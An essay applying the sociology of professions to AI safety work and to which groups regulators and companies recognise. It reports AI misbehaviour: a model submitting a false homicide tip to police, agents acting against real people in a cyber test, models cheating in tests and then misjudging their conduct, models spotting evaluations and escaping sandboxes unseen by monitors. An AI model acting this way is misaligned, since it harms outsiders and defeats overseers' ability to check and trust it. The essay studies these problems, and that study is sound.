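# Which professions claim AI safety work, and whom regulators and firms recognise

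## What does it mean for a profession to claim AI safety work?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse or behaviour their developers never intended. It includes many jobs. Some people retrain models that behave badly. Evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do. Others design the computing environments in which models operate, write companies' published safety policies, or check from outside that a company has kept to its policy. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies build.

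No single occupation controls AI safety work. Machine-learning researchers, alignment specialists, safety engineers, security professionals, AI ethicists, auditors and lawyers each claim some or all of it for people with their training. Lawyers and accountants have held licences for more than a century, while "alignment specialist" is barely a settled job title. The dispute matters in practice because a government that wants outside checks on AI developers has to decide who may carry them out, as California did in its 2026 statutes on AI auditors. One option is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI risks. Someone then has to decide what its staff should know.

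### How professions compete for tasks

Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, sketched an account of how professions compete for work in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), a study of lawyers in England and the United States, and set it out in full in *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier scholars had mostly studied how professions organise themselves, and Abbott thought they had overlooked the work itself. In his account, professions survive by controlling particular tasks. Several professions usually want the same tasks, so the history of any profession depends heavily on what neighbouring professions were doing at the time.

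Abbott calls a profession's accepted claim to control a kind of work its jurisdiction, which is distinct from the legal authority of a court or state. A profession justifies this claim through diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis sorts a messy situation into a category the profession recognises, and treatment applies a remedy that belongs to that category. Inference is the reasoning a practitioner needs when the link from diagnosis to remedy is not obvious. A doctor needs far more inference to treat a patient who says "I'm tired all the time" than a clerk needs to stamp a form.

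The amount of inference matters because work that needs very little of it is easy to hand to lower-paid staff. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review, retells an example from Abbott's book in which cataloguing began as an esoteric skill but passed to clerical staff after librarians wrote down the rules thoroughly. Evaluators of AI models face a similar risk. If testing a model comes to mean running a public benchmark and reading off the score, almost anyone can do it, and the evaluators' claim to special competence weakens as the benchmark improves.

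Abbott's definition of a profession centres on abstract knowledge, the general theory behind diagnosis, inference and treatment that lets a profession redefine new problems as its own. In a passage that the 2019 review quotes, Abbott says that many occupations fight over turf, but only professions expand by "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". Skill with pipes gives a plumber no obvious route into other people's work. By contrast, a security professional who thinks in terms of attackers, access and privileges can see a misbehaving AI model as an untrustworthy insider, and an accountant who thinks in terms of claims and evidence can see the same model's safety documents as something to audit. Neither needs to know much about neural networks to claim the problem. Most of the arguments over AI safety work are about whether they can then offer a treatment that works.

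### Where disputes get decided

A profession that claims work has to persuade others that the work belongs to it. Abbott distinguishes three arenas in which people decide such claims: the workplace, public opinion and the law. In the workplace, managers and colleagues settle who actually does the task. The public forms a rough picture of whose job it is. Legislatures and courts can reserve the work for licence holders or specify who is competent to do it.

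A profession can win its claim in one arena, such as the law, and fail in another, such as the workplace. The American Bar Association spent much of the 1930s and 1940s negotiating agreements with rival occupations over who could do which work. It reached agreements with collection agencies in 1937, trust companies and broadcasters in 1941, estate agents in 1942 and accountants in 1944. American lawyers regarded these agreements as a great achievement. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* is almost dismissive of them, because they concerned the legal and public arenas and had little to do with what happened at work. The other occupations seem to have ignored at least the state-level agreements. The same could easily happen with AI if a statute names a certain kind of auditor but an engineer inside the company still makes the decisive judgement.

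Abbott collected complaints about unqualified people doing legal work, in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. The lawyers' chief competitors were corporations in America and the state in England, not other professions as Abbott had expected. Work can also drift away from a profession without a contest. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' body, observed that City of London merchants had tired of the delay and cost of the High Court and had taken their commercial disputes to private arbitrators. The developers of frontier AI models are few, rich and free to give safety work to whomever they like, so a similar drift is at least as likely as an open contest.

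### How disputes end

Abbott calls an arrangement that ends or pauses a dispute a settlement. Every profession would like a settlement that gives it full control. In 1889 the US Supreme Court, in *Dent v. West Virginia*, upheld a state law that let only approved physicians practise medicine. Frank Dent, whose medical college the state board of health did not accept, lost the right to treat patients. Sociologists call it closure when work is restricted to people who hold a licence, a registration or a credential. Full control can also pass to another profession or break down. The clergy once had the main claim on helping people with their private troubles, but psychotherapists took over much of that work.

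Under subordination, two groups do the work and one of them is in charge. When Florence Nightingale brought nurses to the British military hospital at Scutari in 1854, she kept them away from the patients until the army's doctors asked for help. Hospital nursing developed on that basis, with doctors giving orders and nurses carrying them out, though in practice nurses have always done more than the formal division of work allows.

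In a division of labour, professions split the work as rough equals. American lawyers and accountants agreed to do this in 1944, after a long and bitter quarrel over income tax, which involves both law and accounting. An advisory role is weaker. At Daniel M'Naghten's murder trial in London in 1843, physicians testified about his state of mind. Their evidence was decisive in practice, but the jury returned the verdict of insanity and lawyers controlled the proceedings.

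Abbott describes two more arrangements. A profession may keep control of the theory while others do the daily practice, or two professions may do the same work for different clients. Either is plausible in AI safety. Alignment researchers could design evaluations that other people run, and different professions could check small and large companies.

The theory is limited as a forecasting tool because it has many variables and doesn't weight them. According to the 2019 review, a reader can use it to predict where a dispute will start, but not who will win.

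### Arguing about who is a real expert

Groups in these contests spend a lot of effort describing each other. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary work, meaning argument about what counts as real expertise in a field and who lacks it. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted public money and respect for science. Tyndall presented science as practical, factual and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when arguing against engineers and mechanics, who could claim to be at least as useful. The two descriptions were in tension because each answered a different rival. Claims about AI safety probably follow the same pattern. A researcher who says that a problem is "really" a security problem, or that another group's work is "not safety", may be right but is also competing for the work.

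Gil Eyal, another sociologist, thinks that too much attention to such bids hides how expert work gets done. He distinguishes experts, the people who claim a task, from expertise, the network of people, instruments, methods and institutions needed to perform it. In his main case, autism, parents, psychologists and therapists, and not psychiatrists alone, produced the modern way of recognising and treating the condition. They did so with new checklists and treatments, after the large institutions for children with intellectual disabilities had begun to close. Huising, Elmholdt and Mäkinen (2026), in *Expertise in and Around Organizations*, build on this view and treat expertise as a capacity to have an effect, supported by what Eyal calls a "well-woven web of arguments, procedures, measurements, and institutions".

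They also point out that being able to have an effect does not guarantee recognition as an expert, or the reverse. Some people refuse to credit virologists, who can make vaccines that work, and some pay astrologers, who cannot predict anything. Both errors are possible in AI safety. A licensed auditor with no access to a model's logs lacks most of the network that the job requires. An engineer at the company that built the model has the logs, the computing power and colleagues who know where things break, but is not independent of the employer whose product is being tested. Abbott's theory explains how either of them might win the work, but Eyal's is a better guide to whether they could do it.

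### The seven contenders

AI safety falls between established fields, and the people who work on it use terms from the fields they came from. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Red teaming, which security professionals brought from their own field, means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from malfunctioning control systems, such as those in railway signals or chemical plants, below a set level. Safety engineers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

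Accountants contribute the term assurance, which means an independent professional's conclusion on whether a claim or a set of controls meets stated criteria. Licensed accountants in the United States are called certified public accountants (CPAs). An AI audit is an outside assessment of an AI system or its developer against a law, a standard or a stated policy. Not every AI audit gives assurance in the accountants' sense, and people who sell audits do not always make the difference clear.

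| Contender | Core method | What they say the problem is | Licence, exam or disciplinary body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Training experiments, benchmarks | Models behave unreliably outside the conditions of their training | None |
| Alignment specialists | Evaluations of a model's tendencies, study of its reasoning and inner workings | Models may pursue goals that nobody intended | None |
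| Safety engineers | Hazard analysis, functional safety, safety cases | Developers deploy systems without showing that the risk is low enough | All three for licensed professional engineers in the US; many engineers in industry hold no licence |
| Security professionals | Threat modelling, access control, red teaming | Attackers, or the model itself, can abuse the access a system gives them | No general licence; voluntary certificates with exams, which the issuer can withdraw |
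| AI ethicists | Study of affected people, of data and of institutions | AI already harms people, often those with the least power to object | None |
| Auditors | Testing evidence against stated criteria | Nobody independent confirms what developers claim | All three for CPAs; voluntary certificates at most for many other AI auditors |
| Lawyers | Interpreting statutes, contracts and past cases | Developers' duties are unclear, or nobody enforces them | All three |

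Only some of these groups are professions in the strict sense, meaning that members must pass an exam, need a licence to practise and can lose it for misconduct. Lawyers, CPAs and licensed engineers meet this definition, although a safety engineer at a technology company may well not be licensed. Security professionals partly meet it through their certificates. Machine-learning researchers, alignment specialists and AI ethicists have degrees, publications and reputations, but no professional body can bar them from practising. The existing licences cover law, accounting or engineering and do not certify that the holder can judge a frontier model.

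Abbott's own definition is looser and would count more of the groups in the table as professions, including machine-learning research, which has extensive abstract knowledge and keeps using it to take over new areas. The groups also overlap more than the table shows. Many alignment specialists trained as machine-learning researchers and still publish at the same conferences, a red teamer may work on a security team or an alignment team, and many people who call themselves AI auditors started out as ethicists.

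### One incident, seven diagnoses

An incident from 2026 shows how differently these groups can read the same facts. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July the model landed on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips on open homicide cases, and filled in the form. It claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details or sending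 anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

The tip went to spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and several other cases and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

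The author inferred the seven readings below from each group's usual methods, as an illustration. They do not record what anyone in these occupations said about the case.

A machine-learning researcher would want to know how often this happens, which one transcript cannot show. The researcher would collect a few hundred pages with forms on them, some harmless and some sensitive, run the model on each many times, and measure how often it invents facts in order to finish. The cause would probably be that the training data contained far more examples of completed tasks than of tasks the model should abandon. The researcher would then train the model on more examples of the second kind and measure again on pages not used in training.

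An alignment specialist might run the same tests, but to find out what the model was aiming at. The model invented a memory to complete a task it had set itself, on a page about a killing. Any person given the same instructions would have understood that they did not permit this. The specialist would read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the tip as false, and would check whether it thought the website was a simulation. Lying knowingly would be a worse problem than filling in boxes without understanding what they were for. The remedy would target the model's general disposition, and tests in unrelated settings would check whether it is dishonest there too.

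A safety engineer would treat the model's motives as secondary. The hazard is false information entering a murder investigation, and the engineer would list the barriers against it. The first was a written list of forbidden acts, which did not mention forms. The second was the police department's spam filter, which Anthropic had neither designed nor tested. The engineer would attribute the good result to luck and, before any further runs, require copies of websites in place of real ones, a default rule against submitting anything, and a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is tolerable.

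A security professional would diagnose excessive privilege. Somebody let an untrusted program send data anywhere on the open internet, when its task needed at most the ability to read. The standard remedy is to allow only listed destinations, block outgoing submissions at the network and raise an alarm on anything unusual. A security professional would also notice the timing, since security reviewers often look first at the time to detect and the time to notify. Going by Novaknown's date, the tip went undetected for 72 days, and the police heard nothing for another nine.

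AI ethicists would start with the people outside the company. In a statement reported by Fortune, police referred to "real victims, grieving families and investigators", none of whom had agreed to take part in a test of a commercial product. Ethicists would also point out that a vague sighting near a real address can direct suspicion at whoever lives there, and that false leads would burden some parts of a city more than others. They would propose something like the review that universities require for research on human subjects: getting consent from website owners, telling the people affected, and being willing to conclude that the experiment should not run.

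An auditor would ask what Anthropic had promised and who could confirm that it kept the promise. Anthropic itself found the cases, investigated them, categorised them and judged their impact. Because it reports only the cases "identified to date", an auditor would want to know how many test runs it had searched and what kinds of misbehaviour the search could have missed. A CPA would also have trouble with "minimal real-world impact", because assurance needs criteria and the phrase has no obvious measure. The auditor would therefore prescribe a written control over live-web testing, then have an outsider check a sample of logs to confirm that the control operates.

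A lawyer would first ask who may be liable. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. It is hard to say who had that knowledge here, because the staff did not know of the tip and criminal law has no settled way of treating what a model "knows". The lawyer would then consider civil claims and the website's terms of use, and would prescribe legal review before any test that touches outside systems, a deadline for notifying anyone affected, and care over what the company puts in writing.

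Most of these readings are compatible, and a sensible company would borrow from several. They conflict mainly over the missing instruction about forms. An alignment specialist can say that a well-aligned model would not have needed the instruction. A security professional can reply that nobody should rely on a model's judgment when a network rule would do, and the safety engineer would agree. Each side is right about a different danger. Blocking submissions protects the outside world from Anthropic's tests, but the company also sells Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses that connect it to the web themselves, and only a change in the model helps them. Retraining reaches those customers but doesn't eliminate failures, so it isn't enough to protect a police tip line.

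Anthropic's response combined the remedies. It said it was changing its training, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring works. It also notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. But its explanation used one group's vocabulary. The company published the report under the heading "Alignment" and attributed most of the reported behaviours to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the false tip rather badly, because no instruction forbade the form and the model had no restriction to work around. A safety engineer would have started with the gap in the instructions.

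Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes some earlier and more serious incidents, in which its models reached outside systems during security tests, to both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One fix is a classifier, a small model trained to recognise a certain kind of input, that detects attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Machine-learning researchers, alignment specialists and security professionals could each describe this classifier as an ordinary product of their own field.

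## On what do machine-learning researchers and alignment specialists rest their claim?

Machine-learning researchers and alignment specialists overlap a good deal, but they claim AI safety work for different reasons. Machine-learning researchers see safety as part of building a model well. In their view, a model that invents facts or breaks down on unfamiliar inputs is badly made, and the people who trained it know best how to fix it. Alignment specialists think very capable AI poses a separate problem, because a system could do well on every ordinary measure of quality and still pursue a goal nobody intended. In that case, making better models in the usual way would not solve the problem and might make it worse.

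Machine-learning researchers broadly accept that AI safety work matters. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of the profession, 68% of respondents said AI safety deserved more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the 2021 survey defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions, which almost any engineer would endorse, and the change in definition may explain part of the rise. Only 15% of respondents called themselves very familiar with the subject.

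### How alignment became a machine-learning problem

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces alignment research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that artificial general intelligence could end humanity. Machine-learning researchers could do little with this idea in a laboratory. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed some experiments. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and said these could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

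| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the robot's work properly costs too much to do often | Throw out a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers |
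| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the training environment | Try to wash an office pet with soap |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned an old warning about genies who grant wishes too literally into a technical problem that a graduate student could code and test. To limit side effects, a designer could penalise a robot for changing its surroundings by subtracting from its reward the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room and its state at the start. But that robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This works better, although "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot carrying a heavy box should not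 suddenly stop acting. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the room, because a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing. The paper left the problem open.

Amodei and colleagues also did boundary work. They put the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, two centres of early alignment thinking, in a "Futurist Community", and described MIRI's work as "at a more philosophical level" than their own. But they kept some of the same problems, including wireheading, in which a system takes over its own reward signal. Abbott would call this annexation by abstract knowledge. Alignment specialists probably gained from it too, because they could now present their concerns as ordinary machine learning. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

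Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the problems to real-world cases and looked for aspects that the technical categories had missed. AI ethicists have gone much further in criticising the new framing for what it leaves out.

Many alignment specialists think that ordinary machine learning leaves something out. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the main arguments on both sides in *Safetywashing*, though they distrust all of them. One argument for a separate field is that a system's skills may carry over to new situations while its goal does not, so that it competently does the wrong thing. Another distinguishes what an AI can do from how well people can direct it. Sceptics reply that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy human preferences mostly makes it smarter. They add that these preferences tend to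 concern code completion and summaries, which have little to do with human values. The argument about goals is the hardest for sceptics to answer, because it implies that added skill could increase the danger.

### What the published research covers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) counted papers to try to establish what AI safety researchers work on. They found 2,666 results in two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed papers and added 117 papers by following references from 11 influential ones. After screening, they kept 383.

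The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images or mislabelled data. The next groups covered lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control over a system's behaviour, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and data that change over time. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included papers on systems that rewrite themselves or resist correction, and those directly about existential risk. Papers most commonly produced an algorithm and tested it by experiment, while about a tenth offered theoretical algorithms with proofs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends older work on safe technology, and that tying it to existential risk may shut out people who would otherwise contribute.

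These results seem to favour the machine-learning researchers, but the counts depend heavily on the search. It covered AI papers containing words that begin with "robust", "safe" or "align", and "robust" would naturally turn up a lot of work on noise. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, left out most preprints and the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment specialists hold many of their debates. Misaligned goals are also a main topic in the mid-ranked category of weak control, so the last-place ranking of "undesirable behaviour" understates alignment work. The review is therefore poor evidence of how much alignment research exists, though it is good evidence that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with existential risk.

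### Evaluations as the specialists' product

Alignment specialists also needed something to offer people outside their field, and evaluations became their main product. These might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it cheats when it has the chance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

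*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AISI test that shows the usual steps. The evaluator first defines the behaviour. AISI counted as cheating any action that the rules banned, or that fell outside the task, if the model used it as a shortcut to the goal. The evaluator then builds a situation that makes the behaviour possible. Here the models had to find a hidden "flag" in a computer system while staying within set limits. Because a model may act differently each time, the evaluator repeats the task, in this case over 475 runs per model. A person or, increasingly, another AI model then reads the records and marks the runs in which the behaviour occurred. AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, and they called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

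The cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs (about 37) for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (about 67) for GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5, at 11.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%. Evaluators need this kind of judgment, and skill in designing the situation, to keep the work from becoming clerical.

Developers use such results to decide whether to release a model and as evidence in safety cases. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, call evaluations the primary evidence for safety cases across the industry. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release and works with companies to strengthen safeguards based on its findings. It does not order companies to strengthen them. In *Towards technical best practice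 for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers expertise toward future standards and says it does not wish to "mandate requirements". In Abbott's terms, outside evaluators provide the diagnosis and the developer chooses the treatment, so the evaluators have an advisory role, like the physicians at the M'Naghten trial.

### A space between fields

Gil Eyal, the sociologist who treats expertise as a network, has studied AI safety directly with two colleagues at Columbia University. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal, 2026), their paper for the August 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, combines three studies, which cover experiments, co-authorship and job advertisements.

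The study of experiments examines how researchers make a speculative risk, such as an AI that turns on its operators, tangible. It describes four ways: behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. An existence proof, for example, would show that a bad behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. AISI's cheating test went further by measuring how often cheating occurred.

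In *What holds AI safety together?*, Thieser and LaViolette report early results on co-authorship across 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Co-authorship connected more than 95% of the authors in a single network. Fewer than 10% had different affiliations on different papers, but these people made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most had changed sector in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were much more central to the network.

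The result about people with several affiliations is weaker than it looks. An author needs at least two papers in the collection to show a change of affiliation, and anyone with more papers tends to have more links. The researchers also chose the papers by hand, partly from the field's own reading lists. Commenters on the post pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, which could make universities look more central than they are. The researchers agreed this was possible and planned to check.

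Thieser and Eyal analysed 168 job advertisements on the careers site 80000hours.org, according to a summary of their earlier talk in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). Employers wanted candidates who combined academic rigour with industry innovation, independent thought with teamwork, and technical expertise with good communication. The site grew out of effective altruism, a movement closely involved in early alignment work, so its postings may not represent the whole market.

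Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal conclude that AI safety is a space between fields, where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange knowledge and resources. They think the vagueness about who belongs is useful to everyone involved and not a sign of immaturity. This is plausible for researchers, who can move between employers without asking permission, but less so for regulators, who must specify whose reports they will accept.

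### Getting in without a licence

People commonly enter alignment research through a fellowship, a published paper and a job at a lab, often in that order. Fellowship programmes such as MATS, SPAR and LASR Labs pair newcomers with experienced mentors for a research project. According to one commenter on the co-authorship study, MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers. EvalDetectBench came from a similar arrangement, with three lead authors at LASR Labs and two corresponding authors at AISI. Such a project leaves a newcomer with a paper, public code and a couple of established people who can vouch for the work.

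In practice, trust and reputation serve as credentials. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the field relies heavily on both and that its close-knit community risks thinking alike. As a remedy, the paper proposes a code of research practice under which researchers would publish their materials, document their methods and disclose red-teaming results. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing who made it, though the code would not prevent incompetent evaluators from doing the work.

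Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how companies such as DeepMind drew researchers in the early 2010s with more resources, research time and prestige than universities could offer. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side. But a field is not fully independent when its best jobs are at the companies it is supposed to check, even if nobody ever gives an improper instruction.

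### Money and access

Frontier companies usually decide whether an outside evaluator gets access. They either invite evaluators or pay for the work, and the company sets the terms in both cases, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Evaluators have complained of limited information about models and very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges, but a dispute over publishing the findings soon followed. Kalkar and colleagues think embedding could let companies capture their evaluators. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and want evaluation to reach far beyond the frontier labs, so they are also claiming the work themselves.

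University researchers have similar ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 AI researchers who wrote a policy article, including a vice president at Meta, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. Nondisclosure is one of the easier problems to fix, since a journal or regulator can require disclosure.

Apollo Research, which sells evaluations, makes a serious case for giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it says that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and some of the worst risks arise during that period. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending questions to a model.

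Apollo is right that an evaluator working outside the company will miss things, and Kalkar and colleagues are right that one working inside depends on the company. The two positions conflict less if the company neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues discuss funds that would separate the payer from the evaluator, and a government body such as AISI already avoids the payment problem. Neither arrangement does much about career ties, because the evaluator may still go on to work for the company.

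Evaluators can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute responded by pausing its highest-risk tests, tightening internet access, monitoring runs in real time and rethinking how it designs evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's security specialists, helped.

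### Do the tests measure safety?

A model's score on a safety test can rise because the model has become safer or because it has become more capable. Ren and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, devised a way to check. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

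Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of whether a model's answers please people, had a 78.7% correlation with general capabilities. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, the correlation was 62.1%. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher "alignment" score and advertise progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

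This is awkward for alignment specialists, who say their subject differs from making models better. It only partly supports machine-learning researchers, because the scores show that capable models please people, which a model with a bad goal might also do. Specialists can fairly reply that MT-Bench never tested the cases that worry them. Ren and colleagues accept part of this, saying that if those cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The study dates from 2024 and covers models that are now old, but its method still works, and anyone selling a new safety test could publish the same correlation for it.

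### Models that suspect a test

An evaluation is useful only if a model behaves in the test roughly as it would in real use. Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell the two apart. They gathered 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, chosen to bring out that model's ability. The share of answers that pointed to an evaluation became the transcript's score:

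P(eval) = (1/*K*) Σ *v*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of questions, and *v*ₖ is 1 if the answer to question *k* is "evaluation" and 0 if it is "real use". The final measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

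Every model rated transcripts generated by Claude as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini. The identity of the generating model explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts, enough to change a ranking if the evaluator ignores it. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether it considers the possibility unprompted.

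Recent models do consider whether they are being tested. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), warns that several of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

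Evaluators rely on that written reasoning to learn why a model acted as it did, and models now need it less. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also asked models to try to escape from sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so its overall rate was about 16%. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

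Noticing a test does not always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Performance moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

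An informal experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. The line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the added line also hints at what the test is for, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation quite well. If a model's behaviour depends on its guess about the test's purpose, test awareness can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, and evaluators cannot correct for this by assuming every score is too flattering.

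To get around the problem, evaluators can compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also alter a model's internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes, as several groups have done. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a model would need a lot of written reasoning to misbehave, although it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Most of these methods require access to the developer's records or its models' internals, so an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

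## Do safety engineers already have the methods that AI safety needs?

Safety engineers have never relied only on testing a finished product, so the troubles of AI evaluators support the engineers' claim to AI safety work. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, railways and carmaking spent decades learning how dangerous machines hurt people and how to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, and healthcare and high-rise building have since taken it up. AI developers now use the term too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, welcome this but think the developers have left out much of the practice behind it.

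### Finding the hazards

Suppose an AI company lets its newest model write and run code on the company's own computers. This AI agent can reach the internet and read confidential files, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

In hazard analysis, a hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case an agent that has both the weights and a way to send them out. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the agent copying the weights to an outside server. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. An engineer first tries to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by keeping the weights on machines the agent cannot reach. If the agent needs those machines, the engineer makes the event less likely or less damaging, for instance by capping how much data can leave in a day. A "risk owner" must then accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection.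 In Britain the owner must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of further protection would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

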